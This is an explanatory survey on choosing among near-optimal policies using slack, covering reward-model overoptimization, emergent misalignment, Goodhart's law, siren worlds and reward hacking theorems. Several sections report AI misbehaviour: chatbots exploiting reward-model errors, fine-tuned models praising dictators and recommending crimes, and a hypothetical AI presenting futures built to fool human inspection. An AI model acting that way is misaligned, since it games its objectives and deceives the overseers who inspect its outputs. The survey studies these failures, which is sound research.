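Policies that have behaved identically can still diverge. Gross and colleagues simulated a taxi that must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of each outcome, to find a policy that always completes five jobs. They then trained 100 neural networks, each with a different seed, to copy this policy's action in every state.

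The 100 policies fell into ten classes of identical behaviour. The 82 policies in the largest class were certain to complete the five jobs. The other 18 were not, and some of them never finished. Copying the same expert therefore did not guarantee a near-optimal policy.

Gross and colleagues took five policies from the successful class, each relying on different inputs, and required them to complete more jobs. The table gives each policy's probability of finishing.

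| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A longer shift includes situations that the original task does not, such as a new passenger after the fifth job. The expert's example did not cover those situations, so the networks generalized to them differently. Watching the taxi do five jobs, however many times, would not have shown which policy to prefer.

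A majority vote among the five policies did better than a random pick at six and seven jobs. At eight jobs it always failed, while policy 2 still succeeded 23% of the time. Gross and colleagues also considered a permissive rule, which allows any action that at least one of the five policies would take. Among the policies this rule allows, the model checker found one that completes even ten jobs with certainty. The five policies therefore jointly contain the right actions, but the checker needed a model of the changed environment to find them, so the result doesn't show that a taxi could pick them out by itself.

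Gross and colleagues' definition includes only policies that behave identically, rather than all policies with near-equal return, so the experiment covers only a small part of the variety in a near-optimal set. The experiment also measures failure at the taxi's own job, not harm to others.

### Reward models that agree until a chatbot optimizes them

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether equally accurate reward models are interchangeable. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models predicted people's preferences correctly 71.4% of the time on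 average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

They then used the reward models to choose the best of several summaries. With 16 summaries, two reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not. With 64, the figures fell to 43% and 26%. Agreement by chance would be about 6% and 2%, so the reward models had a lot in common, but their choices depended more on the seed when there were more summaries.

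This matters because the top summaries were not all equally good. Choosing the best of 64 raised the average score by 2.21 as measured by the reward model used to choose, but by only 1.68 as measured by reward models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the reward model used to choose.

Training the chatbot itself against a reward model can do more damage. Eisenstein and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the chatbot near its starting point, and varied the penalty's weight. On a task about helpful answers, cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the quality score from 1.43 to −0.35 with the smallest reward models but raised it from 1.59 to 2.32 with the largest. A still larger reward model produced these scores, but it was trained on the same preferences as the others and may share their errors. Ratings from a separate language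 model, not trained on those preferences, showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), optimization leads a chatbot to answers that the preference data barely constrain. Reward models that agree about typical answers can disagree about these.

Some errors don't depend on the seed. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training with any one of three of the five reward models, or with the average of all five, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Averaging reduced how much the chatbot exploited the reward models' errors but did not stop it. Comparing seeds can't reveal an error that all the reward models share.

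Unlike retraining with new seeds, optimization steers towards bad behaviour in this case. But the chatbot was optimizing a flawed reward as its primary objective, with no secondary objective chosen to optimize within a fixed slack on the primary one.

### Narrow lessons and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chatbot on 6,000 examples of insecure code can make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This is usually called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a fixed list of 48. A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged would presumably fit the same examples just as well. Why does training produce the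 broadly misaligned model instead?

The narrow solution may not fit quite as well, or may be hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run with less broad misalignment and an equal or lower training loss, and found no meaningful example. In most of their other experiments, a lower loss on the bad advice went with more misalignment elsewhere. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found the broad solution much easier to reach, judging by efficiency and stability.

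An equally good narrow solution may still exist. Zhang and colleagues searched with only one model and one dataset and varied only the learning schedule, and Teney and colleagues' collages show how much ordinary training can miss. If the broad solution does fit slightly better, a developer would need some slack to choose the narrow one.

Unlike warmth in a chatbot, which developers train for deliberately, broad misalignment was not a second goal that anyone chose. Different training schedules all led to it anyway, so training in this case did not pick evenly among the solutions that fit the data.

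Nadaf proposes that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. He had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same answers after each of two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. From the difference in the model's internal activity, he derived a small set of directions that were largely the same for medicine, code and two other subjects. When he blocked these directions during fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the derived directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

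On this account, the bad examples are evidence about what kind of speaker the model should imitate, and the bad behaviour spreads to other topics because the model imitates the same speaker on all of them. But blocking the directions also removed the bad behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so Nadaf did not find a narrow solution that fits equally well.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the fine-tuned model adopts an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training examples. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no such difference. They averaged harm scores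 over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation for the network layer where it was strongest, so single prompts are probably harder to predict.

The format of the examples mattered as well as their content. Rewriting the same material in another format, such as by turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also found that a "misalignment direction" taken from a model trained on insecure code did not transfer to one trained on bad medical advice. Removing it from the second model made that model more misaligned. This fits poorly with the idea that a single persona is behind all such cases. However, Nadaf extracted his directions before any fine-tuning and Li and colleagues extracted theirs afterwards, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

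The effect is also less stable than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues found that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same insecure code was given an educational purpose. In Nadaf's smaller model, the educational version led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the plain version. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely an artefact of differences in response length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and why such narrow training has such broad effects "remains contested".

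## How much does slack cost the primary objective?

Equally good solutions can behave very differently, so a designer may want one in particular. Getting it usually means giving up some of the primary score. Slack is supposed to limit that loss, but its success depends on whether the limit applies to a policy's total return or to each action separately, and on how accurately the designer can measure the score.

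Much of the relevant work concerns *lexicographic* decision problems, which rank their objectives the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter counts only when the first letters match. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) relaxes the ranking by giving each objective a slack. Its example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. A driver who mainly wants a short trip may accept a slightly longer one that involves less manual driving.

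A third objective adds a third step to the two-step procedure. The designer finds the best value of the second objective among policies within the slack on the first, and allows some slack on that value too. The designer then chooses the policy that does best on the third objective from those within both slacks.

More slack on the first objective can make the third one worse. Miura and colleagues simulated a racing car that minimizes its time, changes of velocity, and visits to unsafe locations, in that order of priority. For example, one plan might take 20 seconds, with 8 changes of velocity and no unsafe locations, and another 22 seconds, with 4 changes and 3 unsafe locations. With a slack of 1 second, only the first plan qualifies. With a slack of 2 seconds, both qualify, and the lowest number of changes falls from 8 to 4. If the slack on changes is 1, the limit is then 5 changes, which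 rules out the first plan, so the car enters 3 unsafe locations.

### Slack on each action

Wray and colleagues' algorithm applies slack separately in every state. It works as follows:

1. For each action in each state, calculate the expected return if the agent takes that action now and then does as well as possible on the primary objective.
2. In each state, remove every action whose value is more than η below the best one.
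3. Using only the remaining actions, find the policy that does best on the secondary objective.

Step 1 assumes that the agent makes no further sacrifices later, but step 3 lets it make one at every step. The losses therefore add up. In these problems a reward that arrives t steps from now is usually multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1. The agent can lose η now, another η at the next step, which counts as γη, and so on:

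total loss ≤ η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

If η = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total loss can reach 100. For example, a robot that gets a reward of 9 at every step when it could get 10 has a total discounted return of 900 instead of 1,000.

To keep the total loss within δ, Wray and colleagues limit the loss from each action to η = (1 − γ)δ. The discounted losses then sum to at most (1 − γ)δ / (1 − γ) = δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the limit for each action is 0.01.

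*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar bound for agents that learn by trial and error. If the agent tolerates a loss of τ per action, its eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). The agent reaches the optimum under a strict ranking of objectives only if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which the designer generally can't know in advance.

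### What the safe local limit gives up

The limit η = (1 − γ)δ is set as if the agent will use its slack at every step. If the agent needs to make a sacrifice at only one step, most of the slack goes unused. According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed in 2015 that restricting actions in this way can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

Suppose a robot in a small maze starts two steps from its goal, with a dirty tile in between. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the secondary objective is to avoid the tile. The direct path is worth 90, because the reward comes on the second move and is discounted once. A detour around the tile takes four steps and is worth 72.9.

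The detour loses 17.1, so a total slack of 20 permits it. But the safe local slack is (1 − 0.9) × 20 = 2, and the first step of the detour loses the whole 17.1. The local rule therefore sends the robot across the tile however large the tile's penalty is, so the result can be arbitrarily bad.

Raising η to 17.1 permits the detour, but it permits standing still at every step too, because standing still for one step loses only 9. Standing still also avoids the tile, so the secondary objective gives the robot no reason to move, and the robot may never arrive. A total slack of 20 prevents this, because never arriving loses all 90.

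Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze of this kind to show where a related method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, fails. The method learns the value of each action and treats all values above a *threshold* as equally good. A threshold is a fixed standard, such as arriving within 30 minutes, whereas slack is relative to the best possible result, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest trip.

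If the threshold is the full reward for reaching the goal, discounting keeps the value of every action except the last below it. The robot then pursues only the goal and ignores the dirty tile. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the robot could still reach the goal afterwards, so it never needs to go to the goal. Tercan and Prabhu also cite an earlier finding that the method fails when the primary reward accumulates along the way, because it doesn't account for the reward already received.

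Their alternative adjusts the policy itself in a direction that improves the secondary objective without lowering the primary one. It can solve mazes where the older method fails, but not reliably. Four of 10 random seeds gave a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time when the primary objective was to reach the goal, and 7 of 10 did when it was to avoid bad tiles.

In practice, restricting actions often does less damage than the worst case suggests. On one of Miura and colleagues' racetracks, the local rule failed to trade time for the other objectives, but the final scores were not very different. In a search-and-rescue task, small changes in local slack caused sudden jumps in rescue time and fuel use, while the method with total slack gave a smoother trade-off. Tercan and Prabhu think the slacks that carry a guarantee are generally too tight for what users want. A designer can use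 a looser local slack, but then has to measure the total loss.

### Slack on the total return

The alternative is to treat the primary return as a constraint on the whole policy. Zahavy and colleagues did this to find different ways of walking. A common way to solve such a problem uses a *multiplier*, a weight that adjusts itself during training:

1. Train a policy on the primary objective alone, and set the line δ below its return.
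2. Train the policy to maximize S(π) + μ · (V(π) − line), where S is the secondary objective and μ is the multiplier.
3. Whenever the return is below the line, raise μ. Whenever it is above the line, lower μ, but never below zero.

With a slack of 0.6, the line for the delivery robot from earlier is 99.4. When the multiplier μ is 0, the robot takes route 4, the most human-like, whose reward of 90 is far below the line. μ therefore rises, and once it passes about 0.011 the robot switches to route 3. That route is still 0.2 below the line, so μ keeps rising until it reaches 0.75, where the robot switches to route 1. Route 1 is 0.6 above the line, so μ falls again. μ then hovers around 0.75, and because each fall is three times as large as each rise, the robot takes route 3 three times in four.

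This is the same mixture as before, which just meets the limit on average. But if training stopped at an arbitrary point, the robot could be left with only route 3, which fails the test. The limit also doesn't hold during training, when the robot first tries route 4. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which uses multipliers in one family of its algorithms, likewise guarantees a safe policy only at the end of learning.

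If a designer has a complete model of the environment, linear programming can solve the constrained problem exactly. The program's variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. Because the program covers every state, it can be large, so Miura and colleagues explore only the states that look relevant. On one racetrack with 74,636 states, their search generated only 3,766 states and still found an optimal policy, cutting the planning time from 362 seconds to 23.

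### When a ranking is coherent

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, ask what preferences a person must have for ranked objectives to represent them. They start from four conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out for rational choice between gambles:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
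- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four axioms hold, a single number can represent the person's preferences, and the person should maximize its expected value. In 1954 Hausner showed that if continuity is dropped and the other three axioms hold, a ranked list of numbers can represent the preferences. A strict ranking of objectives is therefore coherent, but it suits only someone who rejects continuity.

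Shakerinava and colleagues give a case where this is plausible. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The agent then needs only two numbers to compare its options. It first compares the probability of staying safe, and compares the expected reward given safety only if those probabilities are equal. With some further assumptions, they prove that some policy takes one fixed action in each state and is optimal from every starting point.

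This result covers rankings without slack. A total slack greater than zero makes the problem constrained, and Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained problems violate independence as well as continuity. The best policy for a constrained problem may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

Closing a route the delivery robot doesn't use can also change which route it takes. With a slack of 0.6 and no mixing of routes, the robot takes route 2. If roadworks close route 1, the best available reward falls from 100 to 99.5, and the minimum acceptable reward falls from 99.4 to 98.9. Route 3 now qualifies, so the robot switches to it and flattens five flower beds instead of one. A robot with a stable preference between routes 2 and 3 would not change its choice because route 1 closed.

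Strict ranking avoids the inconsistencies of slack, but an agent that puts safety strictly first would accept any delay to reduce a risk by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking is appropriate only when the objectives can't be traded off, and that this may be uncommon in practice. For most goals, a designer will want some slack despite its inconsistencies.

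### Using slack to reduce side effects

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, describe how the box-pushing robot can learn to avoid damaging the rug. It collects feedback about its side effects, learns to predict the penalty for actions it has no feedback on, and then plans again with the predicted penalty as its secondary objective.

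They also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids the harm completely. A planner solves the task normally, then disables every action that causes a side effect and solves it again. The difference between the two returns is the slack required. If the direct path takes 10 minutes and the best path around the rug takes 16, the robot needs 6 minutes of slack. If no path avoids the rug, no finite slack is enough. The calculation works only if the robot already knows which actions do harm.

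That knowledge depends on the kind of feedback. The paper compares several:

| Feedback | What the robot learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | How bad each sampled action is | People can rarely give exact penalties |
| Strict approval | Which sampled actions cause any side effect | Mild and severe effects look the same |
| Lenient approval | Which sampled actions cause severe effects | The robot does not learn about mild effects |
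| Corrections while the robot works | A better action wherever a person interrupts | It treats every other action there as harmful |
| Demonstrations | Where a person acts differently from the robot | It treats every difference as evidence of harm |

In the experiments, the approach reduced both avoidable and unavoidable side effects, and biases in the feedback affected which side effects the robot identified. A short version by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein reports success in three test domains. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues extended the idea to harms that arise from several agents' combined actions. In two domains, agents that cooperated to avoid such harms did better than agents that did not.

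These results are good evidence that accepting a small loss on the task can reduce harm when the secondary objective includes that harm. They also depend on the harm being related to something the robot can represent. A robot that records only its position can learn to avoid one particular rug, but it needs to record the type of surface to recognize rugs elsewhere.

### Why safety should not always come second

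Because avoiding side effects ranks second, the robot avoids only as much harm as the slack allows. If going around the rug takes 6 extra minutes and the slack is 5, a robot that must always take the same path can't go around. A robot that may choose at random can go around with probability 5/6, which adds 5 minutes on average, but it still dirties the rug in about one run in six.

That may be acceptable for a rug, but one run in six would be far too many if the short path endangered a person. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that their approach is unsuitable for safety-critical consequences because it puts the assigned task first. They note that such harms typically call for redesigning the system's model and retesting it extensively before redeployment. Their later work with slack also covers only side effects that are "undesirable, but not catastrophic or prohibitive".

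More slack helps the robot avoid a known harm in this setting, but the designer must choose the amount before knowing every situation the robot will face. If an obstacle later makes the clean path 20 minutes longer, a slack of 6 minutes no longer allows the robot to take it. Ranking safety first with no slack would make the robot take the longer path, provided the safety objective accounts for the danger.

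The ranking can also change with the situation. In Wray and colleagues' driving example, the car gives first priority to roads where it can drive itself, with no slack, when the driver is tired, and to travel time when the driver is alert. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider agents that meet several contexts in one run, each with its own ranking. Separate rankings let a designer put safety first where it matters most without slowing the system everywhere, but a system that misjudges its context will apply the wrong one.

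### Is a solution really within the slack?

The primary scores so far have been exact. Designers can usually only estimate them from test cases or trial runs, so they can't be sure whether a solution belongs to the near-optimal set.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of 1,000 test cases. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary from one test sample to another, is

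√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%. A slack of one point is therefore within the noise. If the line is at 89%, a model whose true accuracy is 88.5% will pass about a third of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 90,000 test cases.

Testing two models on the same cases gives a more precise comparison, because cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose one model beats another by one point, and exactly one of them is right on 40 of the 1,000 cases. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.63 points. If exactly one is right on 100 cases, the standard error rises to about 1 point. The more the models' errors differ, the harder it is to tell whether they are equally accurate. A designer looking for an unusual solution will often be comparing models whose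 errors differ widely.

Testing many models also makes the best score look better than it is. Suppose 100 models are all exactly 90% accurate, with independent test errors. The highest score would be expected to be about 92.4%. A designer who set the minimum score one point below that, at 91.4%, would reject more than 90 of the models, although all are equally good. Models tested on the same cases tend to make some of the same errors, so the real effect is usually smaller. The secondary score is also an estimate, so choosing the model with the best secondary score tends to exaggerate the gain.

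The same problem affects policies. If a robot's return has a standard deviation of 20 across runs, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 2, which is twice as large as a slack of 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 40,000 runs. The guarantee that a policy loses at most δ applies to its true expected return, so a designer who has only a few trial runs can't be sure that the policy's loss is within δ.

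## When does optimizing the second goal increase harm nobody measures?

Slack limits only the loss of primary score. Maximizing the second goal can therefore raise unmeasured harm, lower it or leave it about the same, depending on how the goal and the harm are related within the near-optimal set.

### Siren worlds

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a search that goes wrong in this way. An AI designs possible futures, people inspect them, and the AI then brings about one they approve. It carries out every step honestly, so it can only choose which futures to present. A malicious AI would look for a *siren world*, which seems irresistible on inspection but contains enormous hidden suffering. Any inspection people can carry out is far simpler than a whole future, so much of that future can go unchecked.

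If siren worlds are among the possible futures, an ordinary search for the future that does best on inspection can find one, even without a malicious AI. Armstrong also described *marketing worlds*, which hide no deliberate evil but do well only because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. For example, a future where people keep announcing that they are happy in case someone is checking might get a better rating than a really good future, where people wouldn't do this.

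Here, passing the inspection is the primary objective and making the best impression is the secondary one. Armstrong concluded that choosing at random among the futures that pass would be safer, because siren and marketing worlds are very rare. Their rarity also makes a smaller search safer. He supposed that one future in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10¹⁰² random futures should then find about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren or marketing worlds. A search through 10¹²² should find about 100 siren or marketing worlds, and it would select one of them because they make the best impression.

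### The missing premise

A commenter objected that this doesn't follow. The most impressive future is probably not the best one, but it isn't necessarily worse than the average future that passes. If impressiveness and true value are unrelated among the futures that pass, the most impressive one is on average as good as a random pick, and could be either a siren world or wonderful.

Measurement error alone doesn't explain why optimizing the second goal would increase unmeasured harm. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* considers a measure that equals the true value plus random noise. The options that score highest are predictably worse than their scores suggest but still better than average, so the designer gains less than expected but isn't harmed. If true value and noise are both normally distributed with the same spread, an option that scores 4 points above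 average has a true value about 2 points above average.

Armstrong's argument therefore needs the additional premise that, among the options that pass, those that achieve more of the second goal tend to have less of whatever nobody measures.

The commenter suggested that this could happen when both qualities help an option pass. Suppose every option has a true value and an appeal, each a whole number from 0 to 10, and every combination occurs once. An option passes if the two add up to at least 12. The qualities are unrelated across all the options, but among the 45 that pass, higher appeal goes with lower true value. The average true value of those 45 is 7.3. An option with the maximum appeal of 10 needs a true value of only 2 to pass, so the passing options with that appeal have an average true value of 6. A chatbot could have this problem if users rate it on both accuracy and charm, and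 its developers then choose the most charming of the highly rated versions.

The alternative to optimizing a second goal is often keeping the policy already in use, rather than choosing a near-optimal policy at random, as the objection assumes. People may have adjusted the existing policy for years to avoid harms that no score records. If so, optimizing even a second goal unrelated to those harms would tend to increase them, because the new policy would be no better at avoiding them than a random member of the set.

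### How the shape of the set creates a trade-off

Optimizing a second goal can increase a harm that seems unrelated to it, because the near-optimal set extends much further in some directions than in others.

Let d be a list of small changes to the settings of the policy with the best primary score. Near that policy, the loss of primary score is usually shaped like a bowl and can be written as dᵀAd, where the matrix A describes how steep the bowl is in each direction. The near-optimal set contains every d with dᵀAd ≤ ε. The second goal rises by s·d, which for two settings means s₁d₁ + s₂d₂, and the harm rises by h·d.

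1. Rescale the settings with u = √A·d. The set becomes a ball of radius √ε.
2. In the new units, the second goal is (√A⁻¹s)·u. The best move is to go straight in the direction of √A⁻¹s until reaching the edge of the ball.
3. In the original units, that move is d = √ε·A⁻¹s / √(sᵀA⁻¹s).
4. The harm from maximizing the second goal is therefore **√ε·hᵀA⁻¹s / √(sᵀA⁻¹s)**.
5. For the worst harm anywhere in the set, maximize h instead of s. This gives **√(ε·hᵀA⁻¹h)**.

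Suppose a delivery robot has two settings, its speed and how far it cuts corners across the grass. Let A = diag(100, 0.01), so changing the settings by d₁ and d₂ loses 100d₁² + 0.01d₂² of reward. Reward is very sensitive to speed and barely affected by corner-cutting. With ε = 0.01, speed can change by at most 0.01 in either direction, but corner-cutting can change by up to 1.

The second goal is human-likeness, with s = (1, 0.1), so it depends ten times as much on speed as on corner-cutting. The harm is damage to the grass, with h = (−0.1, 1). It rises with corner-cutting and falls slightly with speed, because a faster robot spends less time on the grass. The two vectors are perpendicular (s·h = −0.1 + 0.1 = 0), which might suggest that maximizing human-likeness would not change the damage.

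But A⁻¹ = diag(0.01, 100), so hᵀA⁻¹s = 9.999 and sᵀA⁻¹s = 1.01. The harm is 0.1 × 9.999 / √1.01 ≈ 0.995, close to the worst possible harm of 1.0. The robot can hardly change its speed without losing too much reward, so it gets nearly all of its extra human-likeness by cutting corners.

The table keeps s, h and ε the same and changes only the shape of the set.

| A | What the robot can change most | Harm from maximizing s | Worst possible harm |
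|---|---|---|---|
| diag(100, 0.01) | Corner-cutting | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| diag(1, 1) | Both equally | 0 | 0.100 |
| diag(0.01, 100) | Speed | −0.100 | 0.100 |

In the last row, maximizing human-likeness slightly protects the grass. Predicting harm therefore requires knowing which changes the primary objective leaves free, as well as comparing s with h.

Most of the harm comes late in the optimization. If the robot in the first row moves in the direction of s, it gets a tenth of the available gain by the time it reaches the limit on speed, and does no harm up to that point. It gets the other nine tenths by moving along the edge of the set, which causes all the harm.

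*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the same explanation for why training on an imperfect reward often helps at first and then hurts. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides. If the imperfect reward and the true one point in roughly similar directions, both rise until training reaches a side. Training then continues along that side, where the true reward may fall. In experiments with small simulated environments and randomly drawn rewards, the true reward fell after an initial rise 19.3% of the time.

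Harm also grows with the square root of the slack ε. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the permitted loss of reward by 99% but the harm by only 90%, to about 0.1.

The example is extreme because only one direction is free. If a policy had 10,000 equally free directions, and s and h pointed in unrelated ones, maximizing s would typically raise or lower the harm by only about 1% of the worst possible increase. Large neural networks have a great many settings, so there is reason to doubt how far the example applies to them. The calculation also assumes that the second goal and the harm change at a steady rate, which is plausible only for small changes to the policy.

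### The same choice can do good

If h has the opposite sign, the same robot reduces damage by 0.995. A designer who thinks both signs equally likely should therefore expect no harm on average from maximizing s. Armstrong's later essay *All I know is Goodhart* concludes more generally that an agent should maximize the measured goal if the gap between that goal and the true one is equally likely to lie in either direction.

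Maximizing s is still riskier than picking a policy at random from the set. It gives a harm or a benefit of 0.995, while a random policy is usually much closer to zero, and only about 2% of the set does harm above 0.9. If people mind a unit of harm twice as much as they value a unit of benefit, the expected loss is about 0.50 from maximizing s and 0.21 from a random pick.

Another of Armstrong's essays, *The reverse Goodhart problem*, shows that expecting harm requires an assumption about the true goal. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People often take it to mean that maximizing a measure U will eventually lower the true goal V. Whenever that happens, the goal 2U − V does better than expected. If U rises from 10 to 20 while V falls from 10 to 4, then 2U − V rises from 10 to 36. Anyone who expects harm must therefore believe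 the true goal is more like V than like 2U − V. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that people fear such outcomes because they implicitly know something about the true goal that they haven't managed to include in the reward.

A reply to *The reverse Goodhart problem* gives a reason to expect V. Two quantities that rise together in familiar conditions, such as a country's GDP and its people's well-being, need some cause to keep rising together in extreme ones. Without such a cause, strongly optimizing GDP stops raising well-being, which drifts back towards its average. This is a loss if well-being was above average to begin with.

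### Omitted features and shared resources

A trade-off is easiest to predict when the second goal and the unmeasured good compete for the same resource. A comment on *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example. True value is x + 2y, but people measure only x, because y has always been 10. Both draw on a shared pool that limits x + y to 20. Starting from x = 2, the true value is 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the rest of the pool and brings the true value to 30. After that, each unit added to x takes one from y. At x = 20, y is 0 and the true value is 20, less than the original 22.

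Raising x would never do damage if the pool were unlimited or if y were worth less than x. Someone who measures only x cannot tell whether either condition holds.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system whose goal includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little further to raise one that its goal includes.

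That isn't necessarily a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The second theorem says when the outcome must be worse than any standard one cares to name. It assumes that:

- people always prefer more of each attribute, and the system's goal likewise rises with every attribute it includes
- the attributes share a limit, so raising one indefinitely means lowering another indefinitely
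- the system pushes its goal as high as it can go
- a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the standard
- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The fourth assumption is a loose version of a condition called compactness. It holds, for example, if the attributes' benefits add up, the resources they require also add up, and each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit relative to the extra resources it requires.

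"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. The system optimizes only two of these. Whichever two the designers choose, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began.

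This argument applies only partly to the near-optimal set. The limit on slack keeps the second goal from taking much from the primary objective, so any other resources it needs have to come from somewhere else, and attributes that neither objective includes have no such protection. But the system has to choose a policy within the set, so the harm can't exceed that of the worst policy there. For example, the most a robot can do to flower beds is flatten all of them. The conclusion that things can get arbitrarily bad therefore doesn't carry over when harm is bounded within the set.

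Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a case in which optimizing an incomplete goal is safe. The goal must include the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, the system must not waste resources, and the changes must be small. Any resources the system takes from an omitted attribute then go to something worth more. This guarantee fails if the system can waste resources, because it might destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. The best way to guard against the worst case is then to switch the system off immediately.

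### When no pair of policies is in the wrong order

A designer might hope to find a second goal that never favours a more harmful policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines two rewards as *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising one reward can never lower the other, although it may leave it unchanged.

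Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because even though it ignores the kitchen, it never gives a worse choice of rooms a higher score than a better one.

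This depends on the robot having only eight choices, one for each set of rooms. If it can choose among them at random, the reward can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic every day earns a reward of 1 and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten earns a reward of 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9.

The main theorem generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly a region where one can adjust the probability of every action slightly, in any direction, without leaving the region. If two rewards are not hackable on such a set, then either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) illustrates the reason with two arrows at each policy, one for each reward, pointing in the direction that raises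 that reward fastest. Unless the arrows point the same way, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if only near-optimal policies are allowed. For any ε above zero, however small, the policies whose return is within ε of the best contain an open set, so the theorem applies to them too. If the second goal and the harm both add up step by step as rewards do, then within such a set either the second goal ranks policies exactly from least to most harmful, or one of the two is constant, or some policy scores higher on the second goal than another while doing more harm.

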